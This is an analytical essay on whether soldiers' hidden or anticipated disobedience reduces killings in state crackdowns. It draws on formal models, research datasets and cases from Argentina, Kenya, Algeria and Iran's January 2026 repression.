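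The daily records could help establish the direction of cause and effect. It would support the view that defections prevented some killings if they usually came before a fall in killings, but if they usually came after the government had begun to concede, the soldiers were probably reacting to events. However, the 21 countries are a poor sample of the world. Chenoweth and colleagues chose countries they found interesting, included extra ones from Africa and the Middle East, and favoured places that had seen mass uprisings. Much of the information on deaths and injuries is also missing, because coders entered only what the agency had reported.

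Larger datasets make estimates more precise, but they don't solve the problem of hidden disobedience. According to the Ash Center at Harvard, the latest version of NAVCO covers 627 mass mobilisations between 1900 and 2021. ACLED, which tracks political violence and demonstrations in every country, collects reports of what happened, where, when and who took part. Those reports can place a particular force at a shooting, but they can't show whether it followed orders.

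Recent work pays more attention to disobedience itself. Nennstiel (2025) defines "security force disobedience" as any refusal, open or covert, to comply fully with an order to suppress a resistance movement by force. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset on disloyal security forces, which other researchers should be able to use to check the 88% figure against a second set of judgements about who defected. But coders can only record disloyalty that somebody noticed and wrote down. Newspapers didn't report on Xu Feng's silent division near Beijing until 25 years later, through one soldier, so a coder working in 2010 would have had no reason to include it.

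### Orders that rulers never give

Anticipated disobedience can also save lives, because a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse an order to kill may not give it. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest this as one reason why nonviolent uprisings suffer fewer mass killings. A ruler may fear losing the army if he orders soldiers to shoot unarmed people.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Let p be the chance that the troops obey. The ruler's chance of staying in power is a if he gives the order and they obey, r if he gives it and they refuse, and n if he gives no order and negotiates or waits. If he cares only about staying in power, he gives the order when:

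pa + (1 − p)r > n

So p must be greater than (n − r)/(a − r). Suppose he has a 90% chance of surviving if the troops obey (a), 10% if they refuse (r) and 50% if he gives no order (n). He then needs to be more than 50% sure that they will obey before he gives the order. If he thinks the chance is 40%, he holds back, which spares people who would have died in the square.

A ruler with little to lose is much harder to deter. If his chance of surviving without a crackdown is only 5%, he should order one even if he is certain the troops will refuse, because he still has a 10% chance of surviving their refusal. This may help explain why mass killings are more common in violent uprisings. Perkoski and Chenoweth argue that a leader whose life is in danger may order a massacre as a last resort, while one who faces unarmed protesters can hope to step down unharmed. The difference between the 23% and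 68% rates may therefore have as much to do with the ruler's chances of a safe exit as with his confidence in the army.

Hidden non-compliance probably deters rulers less than open refusal does. When a battalion publicly refuses to shoot, everyone learns that the ruler has lost control of it. If its men fire over the crowd instead, the protest continues but the army still appears loyal, and the ruler can try again the next day. Suppose this kind of failure leaves him with a 40% chance of survival instead of 10%. He would then need to be only 20% sure of obedience before giving the order.

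Secrecy weakens the deterrent further, because a ruler can't fear disobedience he has never heard of. Perkoski and Chenoweth observe that a government that has already used its forces for mass killing is less uncertain about whether they would do it again. If some of those soldiers secretly fired high, the government will be too confident in its forces, and might order another crackdown that it would not have ordered had it known.

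### Why soldiers' doubts spread

The ruler's estimate of p depends on how the soldiers themselves reason, which researchers try to describe with formal models of repression. These models usually start from the principal-agent problem and add that the soldiers who shoot will face the consequences if the ruler falls. Suppose a soldier expects two years in prison for refusing if the regime survives, and ten years for shooting civilians if it doesn't. If he thinks only about prison, he will obey when he believes the regime has more than an 83% chance of surviving. If he instead expected ten years for refusing and two for shooting, he would obey at anything above 17%.

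The regime's survival depends on how many soldiers obey and how many people protest. Each soldier therefore has to guess how many others will obey, and each protester has to guess whether the soldiers will shoot. A rumour that one regiment is wavering can bring more people into the streets, which makes the regime look weaker and gives the next regiment a reason to waver. A small change in expectations can decide whether nearly all soldiers obey or hardly any do. The ruler knows this, so he may avoid giving an order that would publicly test the army's loyalty.

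A chain of command can counteract these doubts. Leon-Ablan (2023), in *Why do Security Agents Repress?*, models a security force as a chain in which each officer answers to the one above and the lowest officer faces the crowd. The hierarchy makes this officer more likely to repress and deters people from protesting. In the model, one willing superior anywhere in the chain can be enough to make the officer repress. If there are five superiors and each independently has an even chance of being reluctant, the chance that all five are reluctant is only about 3%.

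That result is hard to reconcile with the cases in which one commander kept a whole unit out of a crackdown. The explanation may be that a single determined superior can enforce an order only if he finds out that someone below him is not carrying it out. Xu Feng's superiors apparently believed, for at least some hours, that his radio was broken. Hierarchy is therefore probably more effective against open refusal than against hidden non-compliance by a commander who controls what his superiors hear.

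Security agencies can also fail the ruler before any crowd has formed. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model the agencies that stop opponents from organising. An agent in their model can enrich himself through "politics", using political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power, or through "corruption", making money in ways that take nothing directly from the ruler. They find that when politics is the only option, both the ruler and the agent are better off and the ruler is more likely to stay in power.

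This is because an agent who profits only through his influence on the ruler needs the ruler to survive, so he works hard to prevent threats. Corruption distorts that incentive by offering him income that depends less on how well he protects the regime. The model does not deal with shooting at crowds, but it suggests that lax surveillance could raise the number of deaths even if nobody exceeds an order. Secret policemen who neglect their work may allow more protests to form, and some of those protests will end in gunfire.

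### Milder orders, and harsher ones

Anticipated disobedience doesn't always stop a crackdown. A ruler can choose a milder order that his troops are more likely to carry out. Suppose he wants to clear a square and has three options, with these invented chances:

| Order | Chance the troops obey | Chance the square clears if they do | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas | 95% | 30% | 29% |
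| Batons | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Live fire | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The ruler's best option is batons because he can't be sure the troops would obey an order to shoot. If he were sure they would obey any order, he would choose live fire, which would then give him a 90% chance of success. The troops have prevented a massacre without disobeying anyone, and an observer would see police beating protesters as instructed.

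Fear of disobedience can also lead to more repression. Frugé (2019), in *Repressive agent defections*, models a leader who depends on agents who may shirk or defect. The agents do not know exactly how likely the leader is to lose power. In the model, leaders of every type have a reason to repress, because repression distorts the agents' view of that risk and so deters them from defecting.

Suppose, for example, that half of all leaders are strong, with a 90% chance of survival, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. Officers can't tell which kind they serve, and they stay loyal if they think the leader is more likely than not to survive. If only strong leaders cracked down on protests, officers would take restraint as proof of weakness, put the leader's chances at 30% and defect. So weak leaders crack down too. Officers then learn nothing from a crackdown, so they put the leader's chances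 at the average of 60% and stay loyal. Strong leaders also have to crack down, because officers would otherwise mistake them for weak ones.

In this example, the possibility of disobedience causes the crackdown. The weak leader orders violence because he fears his officers will leave him. If they could not defect, he would not need to impress them and might leave a small protest alone. Something similar may have happened in China in 1989, when Xu Qinxian's refusal increased the party elders' fear of a split in the military and they mobilised more troops in response.

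Rulers who doubt that the army will obey can also give the order to somebody else. Ritter and Tertytchnaya (2025), in *Functionaries of Repression*, note that authoritarian regimes delegate repression to actors both inside and outside the security apparatus. A ruler can use a willing militia in place of a reluctant army before the army has refused any order.

The models therefore predict effects in opposite directions, depending on what would expose the ruler's weakness. Fear of disobedience should reduce killing when giving the order would expose it, and increase killing when restraint would. Only evidence about real rulers can show which situation is more common.

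### Looking for killings that nobody ordered

Counts of shirking leave out killings that never happened because rulers never ordered them. If a ruler gives no order to kill, full compliance would cause no deaths, so there are none for shirking to prevent. A country whose ruler knows that soldiers would refuse to shoot anyone could go for decades without a single act of disobedience, and its soldiers would have saved nobody by the measures used for Kent State or Beijing.

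Research on how leaders lose power has dealt with a similar problem. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean point out in *Going, going, gone?* that many leaders resign because they expect their rule to become untenable, so a study that counts only forced removals misses much of the effect of protest. Official reasons for leaving can also be misleading. Honecker stepped down on grounds of poor health, after voting for his own dismissal. *Going, going, gone?* therefore counts every exit from office between 1945 and 2006, voluntary or forced. This works because resignations are dated events, whereas a decision not to order a massacre usually leaves no trace unless somebody took minutes.

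Accounts of the same uprising can differ on whether troops were ordered to use force. Chenoweth and Perkoski, in *States are Far Less Likely to Engage in Mass Violence*, list Tunisia with Serbia and Egypt as places where the military ignored orders to repress unarmed protesters. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, treat Tunisia, like Chile in 2019, as a case in which no express order to use force on protesters seems to have been issued and openly defied. If they are right, Tunisia's president may have given no order because he expected the military to disobey, and people may now remember this as a refusal.

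Rulers and generals both have reasons to give false accounts afterward. A fallen ruler facing trial would want the court to believe that he never considered ordering troops to shoot, and a general who kept his post would want the new government to believe that he would have refused such an order. Records made before the outcome was known, such as minutes of security meetings, are much better evidence than either man's memoirs.

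A ruler's restraint does not by itself show that he doubted his troops. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, model why authoritarian rulers sometimes stop preventing political action even when their security forces are reliable. A ruler might also hold back because he fears sanctions, expects the protest to fade or does not want to kill people. Counting every peaceful outcome as a result of anticipated disobedience would greatly exaggerate its effect.

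A better test would check whether rulers with less reliable armies order fewer killings, judging reliability by signs that predate the uprising. Perkoski and Chenoweth's results provide limited evidence that they do. Military and party-based regimes were more likely than others to commit mass killings, and one explanation they offer is that such regimes are cohesive enough to give the order with little fear of defection. A recent mass killing also made another much more likely, which is consistent with this explanation because a ruler whose troops have killed before has less reason to doubt them. But a government that killed thousands three years ago may kill again simply because the same people are in charge and still want to.

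Recent coup attempts should be a more direct sign that a ruler has reason to distrust his officers. If anticipated disobedience restrains rulers, mass killings should be rarer after a coup attempt, unless the ruler has purged the army or represses harder to look strong. Perkoski and Chenoweth give conflicting results. They write that countries with a recent history of coup attempts experience mass killings at a higher rate, but in their list of the ten best predictors, they mark a coup attempt in the past five years as making mass killings less likely. Until this contradiction is resolved, their results are not evidence for or against such restraint.

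The cross-national evidence that anticipated disobedience reduces killings is therefore weak, but the mechanism is plausible and could matter more than anything soldiers do after they receive orders. Guardsmen who fired high at Kent State could have saved at most a few lives during the 13 seconds of shooting. A ruler who doesn't send the army because it might disobey spares everyone it would have killed, and no reluctant soldier has to risk prison.

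## Does the choice of enforcers change how many people die?

A ruler using force usually has some choice about whom to send, and researchers can use that choice to estimate indirectly how much reluctance matters. If willing and reluctant enforcers receive similar orders but kill at different rates, the gap gives a rough estimate of how much killing the reluctant ones avoided. Researchers need to know only who commanded or served in each unit and how many people it killed, so they don't have to catch soldiers deliberately firing high.

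Suppose units that supported the regime killed ten people per operation and units that disliked it killed five. If all units had the same tasks and weapons, and the supporters did exactly what they were told, the reluctant units carried out only half of the killing they were ordered to do, so their q is 0.5. If only two in five units were reluctant, the share withheld by the whole force is 0.2.

Real comparisons are rarely this clean. Regimes tend to send harsher units to harsher tasks, some units have heavier weapons or better training, and a willing unit may exceed its orders. Let R be the reluctant units' killing rate divided by the willing units' rate. Let t be how many times as deadly the willing units would have been if everybody had followed orders exactly, and x the fraction by which they exceeded those orders. The reluctant units' withheld share is then:

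q = 1 − R × t × (1 + x)

With R at 0.5, as in the example, the answer varies a great deal:

| The willing units | t | x | Reluctant units' q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the same tasks and followed orders | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Had the same tasks and killed 20% more than ordered | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Had tasks half as deadly again and followed orders | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Had tasks half as deadly again and killed 20% more than ordered | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
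| Had the same tasks and quietly withheld 20% themselves | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The gap usually overstates what reluctance prevented, but it can also understate it, because even a loyal unit may contain men who hold back.

### Officers' beliefs in Argentina

The best evidence that enforcers' views affect how much violence they commit comes from Argentina's "Dirty War", in which the armed forces abducted, tortured and killed suspected opponents. Scharpf (2018), in *Ideology and state terror*, used historical records from 1975 to 1981 to identify military commanders' beliefs and behaviour. Nationalist officers in the infantry, artillery and communications branches committed significantly more violence than liberal officers in the cavalry, who rejected the terror programme.

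This is close to the ideal comparison, because the officers served the same government in the same army and campaign. An officer also normally joins his branch long before he commands a district, so the killing is unlikely to have determined his branch. But a statistically significant difference can be small, and it reflects reluctance only if the two groups had similar districts. If infantry officers more often commanded industrial cities, with more union activists and guerrillas to pursue, they would have killed more people even if they had shared the cavalry's politics.

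The Dirty War also made it easier for commanders to disobey than a street crackdown does. A commander who arrested few people could report that his district contained few subversives, and his superiors would have struggled to disprove it. He could also delay for months, whereas an officer ordered to clear a square has minutes, and his superiors can see whether he has done it. Reluctance therefore probably made more difference in Argentina than it would in a typical crackdown. Some of the officers may also have refused openly, so the gap may include more than hidden non-compliance.

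Career pressure, as well as conviction, could make an officer willing. Scharpf and Christian Gläßel examined the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. They found that officers with poor records, who had little hope of promotion and risked discharge, were more likely to join the secret police because the work could rescue their careers. An officer who needs to impress his superiors has a reason to do more than they ask. If many of the willing enforcers were in this position, x is above zero and part of the gap is due to their doing more than they were asked.

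### Who gets sent where in Kenya

Argentina's cavalry officers took part in the campaign despite their doubts. Many rulers try to avoid relying on officers who have doubts by deciding in advance who will serve where. In the 1990s Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, had to compete in multi-party elections and relied on local security officers to coerce voters. Hassan (2017) analysed 8,000 local security appointments from that decade in *The Strategic Shuffle* and found that the government sent officers from the president's ethnic group to swing areas and kept officers from the opposition's ethnic groups out of those areas.

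In a summary of Hassan's later book on Kenya, *Regime Threats and State Solutions*, Pearson and Hassan explain that officials with deep local roots are unwilling to coerce the people they live among. Leaders therefore use such officials where they want to win people over, and outsiders where they expect to need force. They send the most loyal officers to the places that matter most to them as leaders. Elfversson (2023) notes in a review of the book that these places change with the political system. Under authoritarian rule, they are the leader's own base and the opposition's strongholds. Under competitive elections, swing areas become more important than opposition ones.

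The care Kenya's leaders took over thousands of these postings is good evidence that they thought the choice of enforcer mattered, but it isn't evidence that the choice changed how many people were killed. The benefit reported in *A State of Change* (Hassan 2014) is electoral. Attempts to coerce and co-opt ethnic groups with no candidate of their own raised the incumbent's local share of the vote. An officer can do that without killing anyone, by breaking up opposition meetings or handing out land.

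Kenya also shows why a simple comparison of districts would mislead. Suppose districts run by the president's co-ethnics had twice as many political killings as the rest. The officers might have been more willing to kill, or the president might have sent them where he wanted the most coercion. In the second case, t would be well above 1. Vacancies the president did not choose would allow a fairer test. If a loyal officer died suddenly and a less loyal one happened to take over, any change in the violence would be easier to attribute to the change of officer.

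Pearson and Hassan explain that rulers give some posts to a rival's followers to help prevent coups, which are usually a more pressing threat than protests. Most state bureaucracies therefore contain people the leader does not fully trust. He can keep them away from unrest when it is confined to a few districts, but a nationwide uprising may force him to use everyone. Reluctance should thus save a larger share of lives in a national uprising than in a local riot.

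### Do conscripts kill fewer people?

People often expect conscripts to show restraint, since they serve for only a year or two and come from the same families as the protesters. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) tested how this expectation affects civilians. In an online experiment during Algeria's 2019 uprising, they reminded some Algerians that the army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. In data covering 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given country and year, after controls for other causes. Countries with conscription also had larger protests and more defections.

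The largest test of soldiers' behaviour suggests, however, that activists are often wrong about conscripts. Johnson and Margulies (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, identified more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and coded whether and how soldiers responded to each. They found no evidence that conscription makes soldiers less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence that soldiers are less violent in countries where a larger share of the population serves. Conscription did make regimes more likely to send soldiers against protests.

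More frequent deployment could cancel out any restraint conscripts show. As an invented example, suppose conscripts kill 30% fewer people per deployment than volunteers but are deployed 50% more often. They would then cause 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as many deaths as volunteers, or 5% more.

This result is strong evidence that conscription is not a safeguard, but weaker evidence against hidden non-compliance. Suppose half a company fires over the crowd and the other half fires into it, killing five people where a fully obedient company would have killed ten. A measure of whether soldiers used violence would be the same in both cases. Conscription is also a crude measure of reluctance, because an army with conscripts usually has professional units too, and a careful ruler will send those to the worst confrontations. To find out whether conscripts aim to miss, researchers would need to know which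 battalion was on the street and how many people it killed.

### What Algerian soldiers expected

Asking soldiers directly avoids having to guess their attitudes from how they were recruited. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) did this during the Hirak, the weekly mass protests that began in February 2019 when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika sought a fifth term. An in-person survey would have been dangerous, so Grewal recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements. Nearly 19,000 Algerians completed the questionnaire, and 3,993 reported military experience. He removed those who did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, gave no rank or gave inconsistent answers, such as generals and unemployed people on active duty. This left 2,235 people, about a third of them still serving.

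Grewal asked respondents whether the military would obey or refuse an order to repress the protesters. Most (73.5%) thought it would refuse, 10.5% thought it would obey, and the rest were neutral. In addition, 71% agreed that officers might want to preserve the system but that ordinary soldiers would not fire on their countrymen.

The 73.5% figure cannot be read as a withheld share of about 0.7, because Grewal asked what "the military" would do. He deliberately avoided asking about respondents' own conduct, which would have invited them to admit either disloyalty or a readiness to hurt people. If every respondent believed that 60% of soldiers would refuse, all of them might answer that the military would refuse, and the figure would be 100%. The question also concerned refusal, which a superior would notice, so it could miss a soldier who expects his army to obey but plans to fire high himself.

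Stated expectations are a poor guide to conduct. Before Milgram ran his obedience experiments, he asked psychiatrists, students and other adults to predict the results, and they expected almost everyone to defy the experimenter. Most of the volunteers in the first experiment obeyed to the end. Algerian soldiers knew their own army much better than Milgram's forecasters knew his volunteers, but most of them were also predicting responses to an order that nobody had given.

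Nobody gave the order to shoot later either, so soldiers and police had no such order to evade. The regular army never deployed against the protesters, soldiers and police never fired on them, and only one protester was killed in a year of mass demonstrations. The survey fits better with anticipated disobedience, since a government that shared its soldiers' expectations would have had good reason not to order them to shoot. But even this is uncertain, because Grewal's advertisements started on 1 April 2019, the day before Bouteflika resigned at the army chief's demand. Nearly all the respondents therefore knew that the army had already abandoned the president, which may have made a refusal to shoot seem more likely.

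The sample could be biased in either direction. It excluded people without internet access, so it missed the poorest conscripts, who Grewal thinks are the most likely to desert. But soldiers who sympathised with the protests may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about politics.

Grewal's experiment on what changes these expectations is more informative. Before asking about repression, he showed randomly chosen groups of about 330 people a short factual reminder. One group read about the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. This made conscripts about ten percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers about eight points less likely. Without the reminder, conscripts and volunteers did not differ. A reminder that Russia, the army's main arms supplier, backed the regime reduced expectations of restraint by about seven points. Officers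 expected less restraint after reading that the opposition had called for democratic control of the armed forces.

Respondents were also about ten percentage points more likely to expect restraint if they saw the protests as completely nonviolent. Among senior officers the difference was about 35 points, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 70 of them. If they saw violence as rarely as the rest of the sample did, it depends on the answers of about ten officers who saw any. Together, though, the results suggest that reluctance depends on the situation as well as on the type of soldier, so a conscript who would hold his fire at a peaceful march might shoot after somebody throws a petrol bomb.

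Algeria's history supports this. In 1988 the same army crushed riots and killed hundreds of people. Grewal attributes the change partly to the protesters' peaceful methods and partly to regret about the 1990s, when the army cancelled an election in a coup and the civil war that followed killed over 200,000 people. Respondents who opposed the coup were about five points less supportive of repression. A single label such as "willing" or "reluctant" therefore doesn't describe the Algerian military accurately in both periods.

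Elsewhere, who is recruited seems to matter more. Grewal describes research showing that armies tend to defend the regime when rulers fill them with their own ethnic or religious group. Bahrain's largely Sunni military repressed a mainly Shia uprising in 2011 even though the protesters were strongly committed to nonviolence, while Tunisia's neglected army abandoned its president despite some violence by protesters. But rulers who rely on such armies may also give harsher orders. *Ethnicity, Nonviolent Protest, and Lethal Repression in Africa* argues that governments with a small ethnic base find peaceful protest more threatening because the opposition can draw on so many excluded people. If a frightened minority government both orders more killing and has more willing soldiers, we can't tell from comparing its death toll with another country's how much of the difference is due to the orders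 and how much to the soldiers.

### Militias and the jobs they are given

Rulers can also turn to auxiliaries, armed groups such as militias and civil defence forces that are outside the regular security apparatus. Governments give these groups different work than they give soldiers and police. Even if auxiliaries have fewer scruples, the difference in death tolls is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the regulars hold back.

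Koren and Mukherjee (2021), in *Civil Dissent and Repression*, studied which forces African governments used between 2007 and 2011, with monthly data for each country and a statistical method that allows protest and repression to influence each other. Governments tended to use police and other official forces against riots, when control over the men mattered most. They tended to use auxiliaries against nonviolent protests, when being seen to attack peaceful people would hurt the government. In Koren and Mukherjee's data on urban protest in Pakistan from 2006 to 2015, official forces carried out the repression in 77% of the repressed riots and 38% of the repressed nonviolent protests. Informal groups did so in 17% and 62%.

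This division of labour can hide a real difference in how deadly the forces are or create a false one. Suppose a government represses 100 riots and 100 peaceful protests, divided between the forces according to the Pakistani percentages, and that repressing a riot kills ten people on average and repressing a peaceful protest kills two, whichever force does it. The police would handle 77 riots and 38 peaceful protests and kill about 7.4 people per event. The militias would handle 17 riots and 62 peaceful protests and kill about 3.7. The police would look twice as deadly as the militias, even though both kill the same number on average at each type of event.

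The harshest units do not always get the harshest tasks. In Pakistan, the more dangerous work went mostly to the police, the better-controlled force, and a comparison that ignored this would make militias look gentler than they are. Researchers have to compare police at riots with militias at riots, ideally riots of similar size.

Even then, a militia's death toll is a poor estimate of the toll under full obedience. Koren and Mukherjee describe research showing that auxiliaries make repression more likely, and they cite Mitchell, Carey and Butler (2014) for the idea that loose ties to a militia let a government plausibly deny responsibility for what the militia does. A government that wants deniability has a reason to keep its instructions vague, so there may be no order precise enough to define full compliance. The militia may also have its own aims. In Tajikistan, the regime's alliance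 with militias prolonged the conflict and increased civilian casualties. If a militia kills 20 people where a police unit killed ten, the police may have shown restraint, or they may have done exactly what the government wanted while the militia killed for its own reasons.

### How large could the effect be?

The studies of conscripts don't rule out that the choice of enforcer makes no difference to deaths, but Scharpf's comparison makes this unlikely for commanders with time and discretion. The estimate depends mostly on how unfair the comparison is. The invented twofold gap shows this, if we assume that the willing units followed their orders and the reluctant ones would have done two fifths of the killing under full obedience. If both had equally deadly tasks, q for the whole force is 0.2, and the reluctant units saved 25 people for every 100 who died. That figure falls to 11 if the willing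 units' tasks were 1.5 times as deadly as the reluctant units' tasks, and to zero if they were twice as deadly. If other units compensated by killing more, the figures of 25 and 11 would be lower.

A gap of that size between commanders would still be weak evidence of how soldiers aim. A commander can prevent deaths by reporting that he found no subversives or by keeping a company in its trucks, even if his men have no scruples. A rifleman may shoot straight despite hating the government because his sergeant is standing beside him, or fire high despite supporting it because he has never shot anyone before. The range of 0 to about 0.4 for the men who fired at Kent State comes from a single volley and depends on an order that may never have been given. But it is based on shots fired at a crowd, so it is a better guide to how soldiers behave in a firing line than the political views of Argentine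 cavalry officers.

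## How much obedience can regimes recover?

Besides choosing willing enforcers, a ruler can counter reluctance by keeping other forces ready, posting watchers behind the line, punishing refusal, teaching soldiers to see the crowd as enemies, and leaving much of the shooting to a few men with machine guns. Iran's government appears to have used nearly all of these measures in January 2026, when its security forces killed thousands of protesters, most of them within two days.

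Regimes can lower the withheld share, q, by making reluctant men shoot or by keeping them away from the crowd. They can also raise compensation, c, by having others on hand to do the killing that reluctant men avoid. Restraint prevents a fraction q(1 − c) of the full-compliance toll, so the effects of the two kinds of countermeasure multiply. If full compliance would kill 1,000 people, q is 0.3 and nobody compensates, restraint saves 300 lives. Halving q reduces that to 150, and if other units then make up for half of the remaining restraint, it falls to 75, a quarter of the original number.

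### Which step each measure secures

| Countermeasure | Step it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal commanders, and secrecy towards the rest | Officers pass the order down | The men under a loyal commander may still have doubts |
| Parallel forces held ready | A unit arrives | They cannot be everywhere in a national uprising |
| Conscripts sent to guard buildings | Enforcers fire | Little, while there are enough others to shoot |
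| Units from another region or country | Enforcers fire | They are few and don't know the streets |
| Watchers and punishment | Enforcers fire | Aim, which is hard to judge from behind |
| Indoctrination | Enforcers fire and aim | Men who only pretend to believe |
| Machine guns and snipers | Enforcers aim and hit | The few people who operate the weapons |
| Raids on hospitals | The wounded die | People whom friends treat at home |

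Deng's replacement of a reluctant general in Beijing belongs in the first row, and Dyer's order at Amritsar to fire lower in the fifth.

Punishment does little to deter hidden non-compliance unless somebody is watching. The reluctant soldier in the earlier example faced an expected sentence of only about ten weeks for firing high. If he would accept up to a year in prison to avoid shooting at a crowd, tripling the ten-year penalty won't change his mind, because it raises his expected sentence only to seven months. But if superiors keep the ten-year penalty and catch one in five of the men who fire high, his expected sentence rises to two years, and he shoots at the crowd.

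Heavier penalties do deter open refusal, so a ruler who raises them without improving supervision will turn some open refusals into hidden ones.

### Iran's layers of force

The protests began on 28 December 2025 over an economic crisis and spread to all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The killing escalated soon afterwards. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

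Iran has several forces that can do this. After the 1979 revolution, the new government created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps to protect itself from supporters of the Shah, whose army had just collapsed. The Guards control the Basij, a volunteer militia. The police have a riot force, the Special Units. The regular army, the Artesh, relies on conscripts.

On the night of 8 January the Special Units, the Guards, armed Basij members and plainclothes agents went to the protest sites. The army mostly stayed away from the crowds. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) notes that the government seemed hesitant to use the army against protesters, that many conscripts have noncombat jobs and that the law bars religious minorities from leadership roles. The army did secure sensitive sites, which freed the Guards to confront protesters with full force,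 according to the news agency The Media Line. A conscript who would never have shot at a crowd could thus make the shooting easier by guarding a government building, without receiving an order to shoot that he could evade.

The government also hid decisions from officers whose loyalty it doubted. In *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), the journalist Roxana Saberi quotes a Kurdish officer in Iran's Special Units who answered her questions in hand-delivered notes. His answers reached an intermediary on 7 January, the day before the worst of the killing began. He wrote that his superiors were almost all Shia and hid their decisions from Sunni officers like him. His unit did not yet have permission to use live ammunition, but he expected an order to shoot to kill if the leadership feared collapse. He strongly opposed using deadly force on protesters, but wrote, "If I disobey, they'll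 kill me."

The officer's account is unusually good evidence of reluctance because he gave it before anyone knew how the uprising would end, when he had no reason to prepare an excuse. An officer in his position had a motive to fire high and good reason not to refuse openly. But he was one man whose answers came through a friend of the journalist, and we can't infer from his reluctance what he or others like him did under orders.

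The communications blackout may also have helped keep enforcers obedient. It was presumably meant mainly to disrupt the protests and hide the killing, but it would also have kept many enforcers from hearing that another unit was wavering. It also stopped relatives from phoning men on duty to ask them not to shoot. The officer's family, for example, had been urging him to take off his uniform.

### Foreign militiamen and heavy weapons

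Several sources report that the Iranian government brought in foreign fighters. *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (Strachota, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, mentions up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq. Witnesses quoted in Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) describe forces who spoke Arabic while killing people in Karaj, near Tehran, and officers in the Kurdish region who spoke no Farsi. Language alone is weak evidence that these forces were foreign, because Iran has an Arabic-speaking minority.

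Even if all 5,000 militiamen came, they could have played only a small part nationally. Iran International's *Over 36,500 killed in Iran's deadliest massacre, documents reveal* (2026) describes Interior Ministry reports of clashes in more than 400 cities and towns, which would mean an average of about a dozen militiamen for each. They would have mattered most if commanders concentrated them in a few places where local men were holding back.

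Heavy weapons probably did more to make reluctance irrelevant. Witnesses told the UN mission they saw security forces firing DShK heavy machine guns, rifles and shotguns at crowds in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026) cites an account of machine-gun fire in Kerman, after which one hospital received at least 80 bodies in a day. It also cites footage of forces shooting from rooftops in Mashhad.

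A machine gun reduces the effect of hidden non-compliance because few people operate it. If five men in a ten-man squad fire high, they withhold half of the squad's fire. If the squad is joined by a truck-mounted gun as deadly as twenty rifles, with a willing crew, the same five men withhold only a sixth of the total. The commander can rely on that small crew instead of finding ten willing riflemen, and crew members can see where their gun is pointing, which makes it harder for one of them to aim away secretly. A sniper on a roof may work unobserved, but a commander can choose him for his willingness to shoot.

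The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found that the security forces also attacked health facilities and beat and arrested wounded protesters, which discouraged others from seeking care (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). In *Iran protest victim* (Chaharmahaliyan, 2026), relatives describe a man who died in August after months of infection from pellet wounds and a gunshot to the thigh. A policeman who secretly aims at the legs saves fewer lives when the people he hits are afraid to go to hospital.

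### Javid Khales and the man who stayed home

The best-known refusal in January was open. Fox News reports that Javid Khales, a young soldier imprisoned in Isfahan, was sentenced to death for refusing an order to shoot at protesters. The only source was the Iran Human Rights Society, which relied on unnamed informants. The US State Department condemned the sentence, but its statement, reproduced in Iran International's *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire* (2026), opens with "according to reports" and so adds no independent evidence.

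If the report is accurate, Khales's superiors arrested him immediately. The Media Line describes a member of the Guards who found a safer way to avoid taking part in the killing. He stopped coming to work on 8 January, citing severe depression and medical treatment. He said that commanders had issued shoot-to-kill orders and that some of his relatives were wounded or missing. He may really have been ill, and his superiors would have struggled to prove otherwise. His absence would have saved lives only if the Guards could not easily replace him.

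The Guards' leadership evidently worried about such men. Immediately after 8 January, the Guards' intelligence organisation publicly threatened to prosecute any "insubordination, desertion or disobedience" in the armed forces. The Media Line cites unconfirmed reports of confidential directives to commanders that anyone who refused an order would face immediate arrest and a special military court. Clerics told mid-level Guards that the protesters were enemies of God, and the police received a bonus of about $25.

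A public threat shows every soldier that his superiors expect some of his comrades to disobey. That could encourage the doubters in a force where each man is trying to guess what the others will do. The Guards' leaders presumably thought the deterrent was worth this risk.

### The defectors who did not appear

Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, had claimed for months that 50,000 military and security personnel had declared their loyalty to him. Some of his advisers put the number at 100,000. He urged the forces not to fire on protesters, but they killed thousands. Critics asked on social media where his loyal soldiers had been.

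Even if these men were there and secretly fired high, the effect would have been small. The Media Line gives estimates of 290,000 Guards and up to 700,000 active Basij members. If all 50,000 sympathisers belonged to those two forces, were as likely as anyone else to be sent to a protest and withheld all their fire, q would be about 0.05. With 100,000 sympathisers, it would be 0.1. The true figures would be lower, since Pahlavi was also counting soldiers and policemen, and declaring loyalty to an exile is much less risky than disobeying an officer.

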